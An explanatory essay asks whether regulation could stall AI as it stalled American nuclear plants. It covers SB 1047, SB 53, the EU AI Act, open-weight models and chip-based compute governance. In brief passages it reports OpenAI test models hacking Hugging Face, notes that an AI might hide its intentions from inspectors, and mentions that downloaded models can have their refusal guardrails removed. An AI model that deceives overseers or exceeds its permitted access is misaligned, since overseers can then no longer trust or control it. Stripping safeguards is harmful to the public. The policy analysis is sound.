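# Could regulation stall AI the way it stalled nuclear power plants?

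## How regulation stalled nuclear plants, and why some expect the same for AI

American companies started building nearly all of the country's nuclear power plants in the 1960s and 1970s. They broke ground on no new ones from the late 1970s until 2013, though the existing plants kept running. This was a stall, meaning a long halt in new construction or technical progress, even if what already exists stays in use. Many writers blame the nuclear stall on regulation, and some infer that regulation could stall artificial intelligence in the same way.

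The AI systems in question are large models, such as those behind chatbots. A model consists of its model weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Training is a very large calculation done on specialised chips in data centres, and engineers measure its size, called training compute, by counting arithmetic operations (FLOP). A government could require companies to get a licence, or official permission, before training or releasing a model, much as the United States requires utilities to get one before building or running a reactor.

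### The inference from reactors to AI

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over in 1975, raised its requirements until new plants were no longer profitable, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), calls the mechanism a regulatory ratchet: safety requirements accumulate, and regulators rarely relax them. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. The listener would probably guess at a war, an economic collapse or a police state, none of which happened.

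The dates make the story look a little stronger than it is, as Heninger admits in a footnote. Work on one plant, Shearon Harris, began in 1978, and work on a different one, Vogtle 3, ended in 2023. In 2016, the Tennessee Valley Authority completed Watts Bar 2, a reactor it had begun in 1973.

Heninger disputes the view that only disaster or tyranny could stop AI for long, and puts more weight on a boring future in which regulation stifles one field and society carries on. Heninger also argues that the work might not simply move abroad, because most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and other countries seldom manage to rebuild such a cluster after regulation crushes it. Even the countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970, according to Heninger.

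Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), gave a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Barnett describes three ways this could happen. Governments could ban the technology out of a broad fear of it, as with human cloning. They could also declare a short pause and keep extending it. Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident began as a three-month measure and ended in a plan to close every plant. Or governments could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that the rules amount to a ban. Barnett's example is American nuclear power, where capacity has stayed flat since 1990, in part because regulators could tighten restrictions with no obvious limit.

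Barnett expects a pause to last because nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe. Inspectors can at least test a reactor's welds, but an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, so a rule requiring proof of safety could go unmet for decades.

The two writers disagree about how long such a stall could last. Barnett points out that training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, and that anyone can copy a trained system at little cost. He concludes that holding AI back for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. Heninger replies that ordinary institutions have held other technologies back for about fifty years, and that methods would improve far more slowly once money and talent had left the field. Their disagreement depends largely on whether the nuclear stall had causes specific to reactors.

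### How the stall worked

A utility needed a construction permit before it could build a nuclear reactor and an operating licence before it could run one, so it could not earn income from the plant without the regulator's approval. The rules could still change after the permit was issued. Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff showing that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The changes often applied to plants already under construction, and crews sometimes had to tear out finished work and redo it.

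If regulators issue a new fire-protection rule in the fourth year of construction, engineers have to redraw the cable routes and electricians have to pull out cable they have already laid, while the other trades wait. Meanwhile the owner owes interest on everything it has borrowed and cannot sell any electricity. At 10% annual interest, a debt of $1 billion grows to $1.61 billion in five years. If construction takes eleven years, the debt reaches $2.85 billion. In practice, owners borrow in stages and so owe less than this, but their debt still compounds.

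Delays also caused further delays. The US Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), a statistical study of plants begun between 1966 and 1977, explains that the longer a project lasted, the likelier it was that another new rule would require rework and prolong it further. Utilities did not anticipate this. For plants begun in 1974 and 1975, they forecast 68 months of construction and a cost of $615 per kilowatt of capacity, in 1982 dollars and before interest. Construction took 132 months on average and cost $2,346 per kilowatt. After a few such projects, utilities stopped ordering reactors and cancelled many existing orders.

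A 1971 court ruling did much to tighten the rules. In the Calvert Cliffs case, a federal appeals court held that reactor licensing had to comply fully with the new National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study environmental effects before they act. Licensing stopped for two years while the Atomic Energy Commission rewrote its standards, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*. That essay favours nuclear power and wrongly attributes the ruling to the Supreme Court. Reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer on average and cost about 25% more. The ruling affected 88 reactors, at every stage from permitting to final licensing, according to a count Pielke cites.

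Then, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did little physical harm. The two million people living within 50 miles received, on average, about a sixth of the radiation dose of a chest X-ray. But the near miss was frightening enough that the NRC suspended licensing and issued hundreds of new requirements, which covered running and half-built plants as well as planned ones.

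The Breakthrough Institute essay disputes the image of a ratchet, which suggests that costs rose steadily. Its author, who co-wrote the best-known study of reactor costs, sees two distinct jumps, each after a wholesale revision of the rules. If that is right, anyone reasoning from nuclear power to AI should watch for a court ruling or an accident at least as closely as for a gradual increase in rules.

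### How much of the cost regulation explains

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in several countries. It uses overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night and so accrued no interest. American reactors that were under construction at the time of Three Mile Island and entered service later had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier reactors, and median build times 2.2 times as long. Since these costs exclude interest, the extra money must have gone on design, labour, equipment and materials. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus took this as a sign that licensing, regulatory delay and changes to approved plants were significant contributors.

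That comparison probably overstates the accident's effect. A project already running late in March 1979 was more likely to end up in the later group, so part of the gap would exist even without the Three Mile Island accident. Costs were also rising fast beforehand. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a 190% rise among the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident, far more than the 25% that the Breakthrough essay links to Calvert Cliffs. However, overnight cost leaves out part of the damage from delay. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that it ignores the longer construction times that almost all modern reactor programmes have suffered.

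*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that construction costs across 107 American plants more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled. Most industries get cheaper with practice. Using detailed accounts for one standard Westinghouse design, the paper found that indirect costs made up 72% of that design's cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs are those of engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, as opposed to the labour, equipment and materials that go into the plant itself.

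Some of the 72% reflects regulation, since much of that engineering and supervision went into showing compliance. The government database behind the figures lists the spread of safety rules first among its explanations. But it also lists designers' reactions to those rules, work that began before the drawings were ready, and low morale. It doesn't estimate how much each one contributed, so regulation's share is unclear.

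Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much regulation raised the cost of one part of a plant, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and roughly 30% of the increase came from safety inspections and quality checks that interrupted work on site. The 30% applies only to this building, whose direct costs were just 3–4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987.

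Regulation may account for more than 30%, even for that one building. The paper attributes about another 30% to research and development, which includes a redesign partly aimed at safety and some of the slowdown that followed stricter NRC quality standards. It attributes the rest to worsening performance on site, but notes that regulation may have indirectly caused some of that too.

Other attempts to assign blame give different answers, partly because they measure different things. In *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices*, Golay and Saragossi (1978) used a survey of utilities and attributed half of construction delay, 15 months on average, to redesign and rework that the NRC imposed. Utilities had an obvious interest in blaming the regulator. Yet Golay and Saragossi thought the ratchet was the inevitable result of how the industry had chosen to bring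 reactors to market, and did not blame the regulator for it.

*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower figure. It models the difference in cost between a well-run plant and a median one, both entering service in 1987, and attributes 22% of the extra cost to the regulator, 41% to the design and management team, 26% to construction subcontractors and 11% to equipment suppliers. Both model plants belong to the same regulatory era, so the comparison excludes any cost the rules added to every plant. The 22% also depends on assumptions, including that the regulator causes all the rework that comes from starting with an incomplete design.

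### The rival explanations

There is good evidence that poor management raised the cost of nuclear plants. The Energy Information Administration found that utilities that managed construction themselves built plants for about 35% less than those that hired outside firms, and only the self-managed plants got cheaper with experience. Interviews cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues suggest that skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing materials and tools, crowded work areas and clashing schedules. But a rule change mid-construction can leave crews idle much as a bad manager does. The Energy Information Administration said that the importance of separating the two effects "cannot be overemphasized", but it could not do so with its data.

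A second possible cause of the stall is the lack of standard designs. Pielke writes that four American vendors sold dozens of variants, so each plant was nearly the first of its kind. South Korea settled on one design in the 1980s and built it repeatedly, and its most recent reactors cost about 40% less than its first. France finished most reactors in its first large series in 65 to 90 months. Both countries regulated reactor safety, so regulation alone does not produce a stall. The lack of standard designs does not fully explain it either, because costs rose within each of the four main American designs as utilities built more plants, and for three of the four designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

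Americans' use of electricity also grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, and utilities no longer needed the plants they had ordered in expectation of a boom. The cost studies offer little evidence of this because they cover only plants that were finished or nearly finished, leaving out cancelled orders. Weak demand would better explain why utilities stopped ordering plants than why a plant took 132 months, though a utility with disappointing sales has less reason to hurry. Expensive plants also weakened demand further by pushing up electricity prices.

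Regulation was a large cause of the stall, and changing the rules during construction was especially damaging. No precise estimate of regulation's share is available for whole plants. The evidence doesn't support the claim that regulation alone killed the industry or the claim that it was incidental.

### American licensing in 2026

Nuclear regulation has started to loosen. The NRC (2026) approved the country's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review. In November it issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor project, a four-reactor plant in Texas proposed by the chemical company Dow. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a new rule meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year, when they often used to take several.

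Bigger changes are still proposals. In July the NRC proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* explains that the package would amend the rules on design changes during construction, which used to cause so much rework. A companion proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" without changing the exposure limits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

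Critics think the loosening has gone too far. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* objects that recent presidential orders shift licensing authority to the Department of Energy, which also promotes nuclear power. Congress created the NRC to end that conflict of interest.

Faster permits have not yet led to a building boom. Dow got its construction permit on an 18-month schedule, but World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that the company still needs an operating licence and has not decided whether to build. That decision will depend partly on whether it can afford the capital.

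### What gave the licence its force

The NRC did not have to search for the activity it regulated, because reactors are hard to hide and cannot be moved. The American industry had little more than a hundred reactors, on fixed sites that took years to prepare, and in the decade after 1976 the NRC began to station its own inspectors at those sites.

The owner also needed permission before building a plant and again before running it, so the regulator could stop a project by doing nothing, and other bodies could stop one by refusing to cooperate. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the builder finished a reactor that never ran above 5% of full power. A commenter under Pielke's post, who claims to have been the NRC's project manager for the plant, recalls that county and state officials had refused to take part in evacuation planning.

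By then developers had already spent heavily on construction. A half-built reactor earns nothing and has no other use, so every month of delay was expensive and every new rule threatened the whole investment. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that in 2017 the owners of the VC Summer project in South Carolina abandoned two reactors after spending $9 billion. Construction accounts for roughly 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so tripling construction costs raises the price of the power by more than 140%, according to the Energy Information Administration.

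At that price, utilities had alternatives. Coal plants, and later gas plants, made the same electricity, so a utility could cancel a reactor and still supply its customers.

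## What AI laws can reach once model weights are public

A company that trains a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do with their strongest models. It can also release an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can download, run and modify. A regulator can treat a closed model somewhat like a reactor, because one company controls every copy. Open-weight models have no single operator, and the 2024 fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 was largely about such models.

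### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training, the developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety plan that included a testing procedure, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

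California's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model just above the $100 million floor, the maximum would have been about $10 million, then $30 million. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to stop.

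Under the bill, the developer would have judged the risk itself, released the model, and sent the attorney general a statement of compliance up to 30 days later. Blocking a release would have required a lawsuit, whereas the NRC could block a reactor by not issuing a licence. The bill left some room for a regulatory ratchet, since a state agency would have revised the compute threshold every year from 2027. But the bill itself set the $100 million floor, so the agency could not have extended the rules to cheaper models on its own.

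Open-weight developers cared most about how the bill treated copies. A developer's duties extended to "derivatives" of its model, which included unmodified copies and copies that someone else had lightly fine-tuned (trained further on extra data). Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, counted as the developer of a new model and was responsible for it. The shutdown duty covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so no developer would have had to shut down copies on other people's computers.

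### Whether it would have crushed open-weight development

Many objections to California's SB 1047 fit the spring 2024 draft better than the bill that passed. The draft had no cost floor, so it would have covered ever cheaper models as the price of computing fell. It also would have set up a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for legislators. Developers would have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The draft defined a shutdown so broadly that some open-weight developers thought they would need a way to disable copies they had given away. The final version dropped the perjury clause and narrowed the definition of a shutdown. It replaced the oversight body with a nine-member board that would have approved regulations, such as changes to the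 coverage threshold, but not individual models.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that companies would stop publishing weights if they were held responsible for what others did with them, and that start-ups would lose the free models they build on. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He thought the law should regulate what people build with the motor. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone else could switch it off.

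Li's worry does not apply to the final text, because a developer has no control over a downloaded copy. The objection about strangers is harder to dismiss. The bill counted removing safeguards as a modification, and it required the safety plan to describe how testing dealt with modifications. A company that sells access can fix a weakness after release or ban a customer, but one that publishes weights has to judge beforehand what anyone might do with them. For a model that could really help someone build a weapon, the bill might well have effectively banned publishing the weights.

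Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, defended it on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, pointing out that the $100 million floor spared start-ups and that the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and considered its demands modest. They were right about the open-weight models of the time, since even Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published that summer, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the threshold. The bill would have mattered for later, more dangerous models, as intended.

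Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require audits or a shutdown capability, and it does not forbid releasing a model because of its risks, so it is even less like a licence than SB 1047 was.

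The federal government has not gone further. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain frontier models for cyber risk. The framework reportedly leaves out open models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, the government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

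### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has given its regulator more power. Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

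Open-weight developers get a partial exemption. If they publish the weights and basic information about the model, on terms that let anyone use, change and share it, they don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models in the top class, so a frontier developer cannot avoid the safety duties by publishing its weights. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and most fine-tuning uses far less.

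The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

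The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, a spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls this remark new for Brussels. By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for further details about safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter that urged the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The letter also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

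The AI Act does not create a licensing system either, because a developer can release a model in Europe without the Commission's approval. The Commission can order a model withdrawn, much as a nuclear regulator can close a running reactor. But it has to build a case first, and the company keeps selling in the meantime, so delay mostly helps the developer, whereas it hurt reactor owners.

So far, the EU has delayed parts of its AI Act rather than steadily tightening it. Before the rules for certain high-risk uses of AI took effect, the EU postponed them to December 2027. It postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

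### From release to imitation

A law has its best chance of containing a model before release, while the weights are only on the developer's servers and an order to one company can keep them there. Once the developer uploads them to a site such as Hugging Face, people in many countries soon have identical copies. A court can make the site remove the files, but the downloaded copies still work and can be shared. An EU recall would not disable those copies either.

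People who have downloaded a model can also change it. They can remove the guardrails that make it refuse dangerous requests, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. This takes a tiny fraction of the original training compute, and they can do it on rented chips without telling anyone.

Open models are already capable enough for this to matter. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, an open model called GLM 5.3 created working attacks from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The largest open models need expensive servers, which a government could try to police. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

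A rival can copy some of a model's ability without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation in their terms of use, but it is not in itself illegal.

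It is unclear how much Chinese developers have gained from using American models to train their own. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters cites an American official who says Washington considers this the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

No law can recall models that have already been published. Stronger ones are easier to stop, because each begins as a large training run at a company that some government can identify, fine or shut down. Nuclear power stalled even though the old reactors kept running. An AI stall could look similar, with the old models in use everywhere and no better ones arriving, although users would still improve the old ones by fine-tuning them and writing better software around them.

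### How long a closed model keeps its lead

If a law slows only closed models, its effect depends on how soon open ones catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the leading open-weight models on 3 December 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. Epoch AI, using its own index, reported in May that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026.

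General scores may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The gap also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI put it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found a cyber gap of 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for earlier open models.

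Suppose an American company has a closed model ready for release on 1 January, but a new law makes it wait for approval. Suppose also that a foreign developer will publish an equally capable open model on 1 May. If approval takes two months, the company releases its model on 1 March and still has a two-month lead. If approval takes 14 months, as the NRC's review of the Clinch River reactor did, the company releases its model ten months after the open model came out. The law would then have delayed public access to the capability by four months and eliminated the company's lead. For the next ten months, the public would have had the capability only in a form whose safeguards any user could remove.

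But holding back a closed model for approval could also delay the foreign developer if it relies on distillation, because it cannot query a model that hasn't been released. The gap was measured while companies could release models when they chose, and it could grow under a licence. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would put the open developers further behind than the figures suggest.

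### Two cases of regulated software

People who doubt that regulation could stall AI often argue that software slips past it. Economists have measured what happened in two European cases.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It estimates that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. Nobody needed a licence to publish an app, yet the prospect of compliance work and fines put many developers off.

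The fall in new apps is the better guide to a stall, because a stall is about new building. The number of new apps fell by half, which is a sharp slowdown but not a complete stop. Many apps are also small projects that earn little, so a modest legal cost can end them. A company that spends $100 million on a training run can afford lawyers, but a university or volunteer group that publishes weights may be unable to.

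Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians used tools to get around internet blocks much more.

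The 50% figure is doubtful. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, followed more than 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The evidence that workarounds increased does not depend on those output figures.

The company complied with the Italian order almost at once and cut off access. Users could get around the block by appearing to be in another country, because ChatGPT was still running elsewhere. If the United States had issued the same order, there would have been no service left to reach. Italians with a downloaded model could have kept using it without a workaround.

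## Control of AI chips as a substitute for the reactor licence

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a government could try to stop the next model by controlling the chips. Regulating AI through chips and the data centres that house them is called compute governance. It could give a regulator some of the power the NRC had over reactors, because a developer cannot start training without chips.

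### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for controlling chips. Developers need data, algorithms, computing power and people who can combine them. Once published, datasets and algorithms are as hard to recall as model weights. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

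Chips are physical objects, and two users cannot have the same computing power at once. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, if necessary by unplugging it. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. A large training run is also hard to hide because it needs a big building with heavy cooling and a lot of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023.

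Very few companies can make AI chips. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that lost access to them could not soon replace them. Some analysts think other equipment could make high-end chips, though less efficiently.

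Sastry and colleagues want governments to act while a model is being developed, because rules on finished models would come too late for the worst risks. Running a copy of a model takes relatively few chips, which nobody can reliably find, and a model might do damage while its developer is still testing it. The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

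### How a chip-based licence would work

Sastry and colleagues list a dozen mechanisms, and a government could combine several of them into something like a licence. Chip makers would first enter every advanced chip in an international registry when they sold it. Officials could then work out who held enough chips for a frontier training run.

Next, cloud companies and AI developers would both report training runs above a set size. Most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so the regulator could compare two reports of the same run.

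A developer planning a run above that size would need permission first. If the regulator refused, the data centre's operator would have to deny the developer access to the chips. Engineers might also build enforcement into the hardware. Chips could require approval from several parties before running a large job, or an authority could disable them remotely. Manufacturers could also limit how fast chips exchange data, so that nobody could link thousands of them into one training system.

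As with a reactor permit, a regulator could block a project under this system by doing nothing. But some of the steps need technology that researchers haven't developed yet, and the paper's nineteen authors disagree about which steps are desirable. A developer might also hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody has shown that this is practical for an AI supercomputer. Even if inspectors find the building, they can't tell from outside what the chips are computing. The owner would have to monitor customers' work, which would give customers less privacy and less protection for their trade secrets. The NRC never had this problem, because a power reactor does only one job.

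### The comparison with uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium in an appendix. The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public for decades, so governments concentrate on controlling the material. Enriching uranium, like making advanced chips, takes rare and specialised equipment, and inspectors can measure the output of both, so controlling the physical input makes up for weak control of knowledge.

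Distinguishing dangerous uses from harmless ones is much harder for chips than for uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3–5%, while weapons usually need around 90%. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% at a power station knows something is wrong. Inspectors have no such measurement for chips, since the same processor can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. A limit on the links between chips would be the nearest equivalent to a limit on enrichment, but it could also slow ordinary scientific computing.

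Few people outside the nuclear industry ever needed enriched uranium, so strict control of it inconvenienced few people. Chips have many ordinary uses, which is a good reason not to license all of them. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI. That would exclude phones, games consoles and most office servers, but it would still cover the large data centres, most of which run other work alongside AI.

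A sceptic could argue that AI has no input like uranium, since data and methods circulate freely. Chips are an exception, but mainly during training. A second bomb needs as much uranium as the first, but a second copy of a trained model needs only enough chips to run it. Controlling chips would still limit how many copies could run at once.

Another difference is that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, has for decades used the same figure, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as the amount from which someone might make a bomb.

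### How a compute threshold erodes

A law based on computing needs a threshold for the size of training run it covers. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's of 10^26 trigger duties for the developer but do not cap the size of a run. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the main run, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

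Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, and auditors can check the amount afterwards. The weakness of this measure is that developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability as algorithms become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Suppose training an AI system to have a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows what it would take to match that ability later, in a run of about three months on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The estimates are based on each chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice and drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

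| When | Training compute | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 | 42 MW |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,000 | 7 MW |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 830 | 1.2 MW |

If governments banned every training run above 10^25 FLOP today, developers could reach this ability legally in about 15 months. To hold it back for longer, governments would have to lower the cap sixfold every year.

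Enforcement also gets harder. A site drawing 42 megawatts needs a deal with a utility and probably shows up in satellite images, but 830 chips would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figures would fall faster than those in the table.

Efficiency gains do less to weaken a rule meant only to identify the most advanced models of the day. Whoever has the most chips can use the new methods too, and will usually still train the best model. Even so, California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is starting to look high. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that only a few models exceeded it, and expected other major developers to cross it soon. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, according to the company's chief science officer (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*,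 2026).

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Some of those plans assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guessed that the strongest Claude models did use more than 10^26. If so, a rule at that level would still cover the models of greatest concern, at least for now, but the figures are unpublished and all of this is guesswork.

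A company with even one model above the 10^26 threshold is a "frontier developer" under SB 53, as the National Law Review explains, so having mostly smaller models does not exempt it. California's technology department must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a worry that companies will deliberately stay just under 10^26. The Claude figures suggest that a leading company could stay under it for most of its models without trying.

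### Computing that thresholds fail to count

Lowering the number would leave another problem. Epoch AI, in an article written with staff of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, argues that a single total counts all computing equally, though some kinds add far more ability than others. The main example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. The extra training likely took less than a tenth of the computing used in GPT-4o's main training run. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered, which training compute does not include.

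Developers also do a lot of computing outside the training run that counts under the law. Under most rules, only a distilled model's own training counts, not its teacher's. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the computing. At that ratio, the student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The ratio comes from a small, old language model and might not hold at the frontier. Somebody also has to train the teacher first, so a cap on large runs would limit what students could learn. Distillation makes it hard to contain an ability that already exists, but does much less to advance the frontier.

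Using another model to write training text can also take substantial computing. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as the main training run. The EU counts this computing, but President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, did not. Neither approach captures what a model gains when it is given tools, such as web search and coding software, after training.

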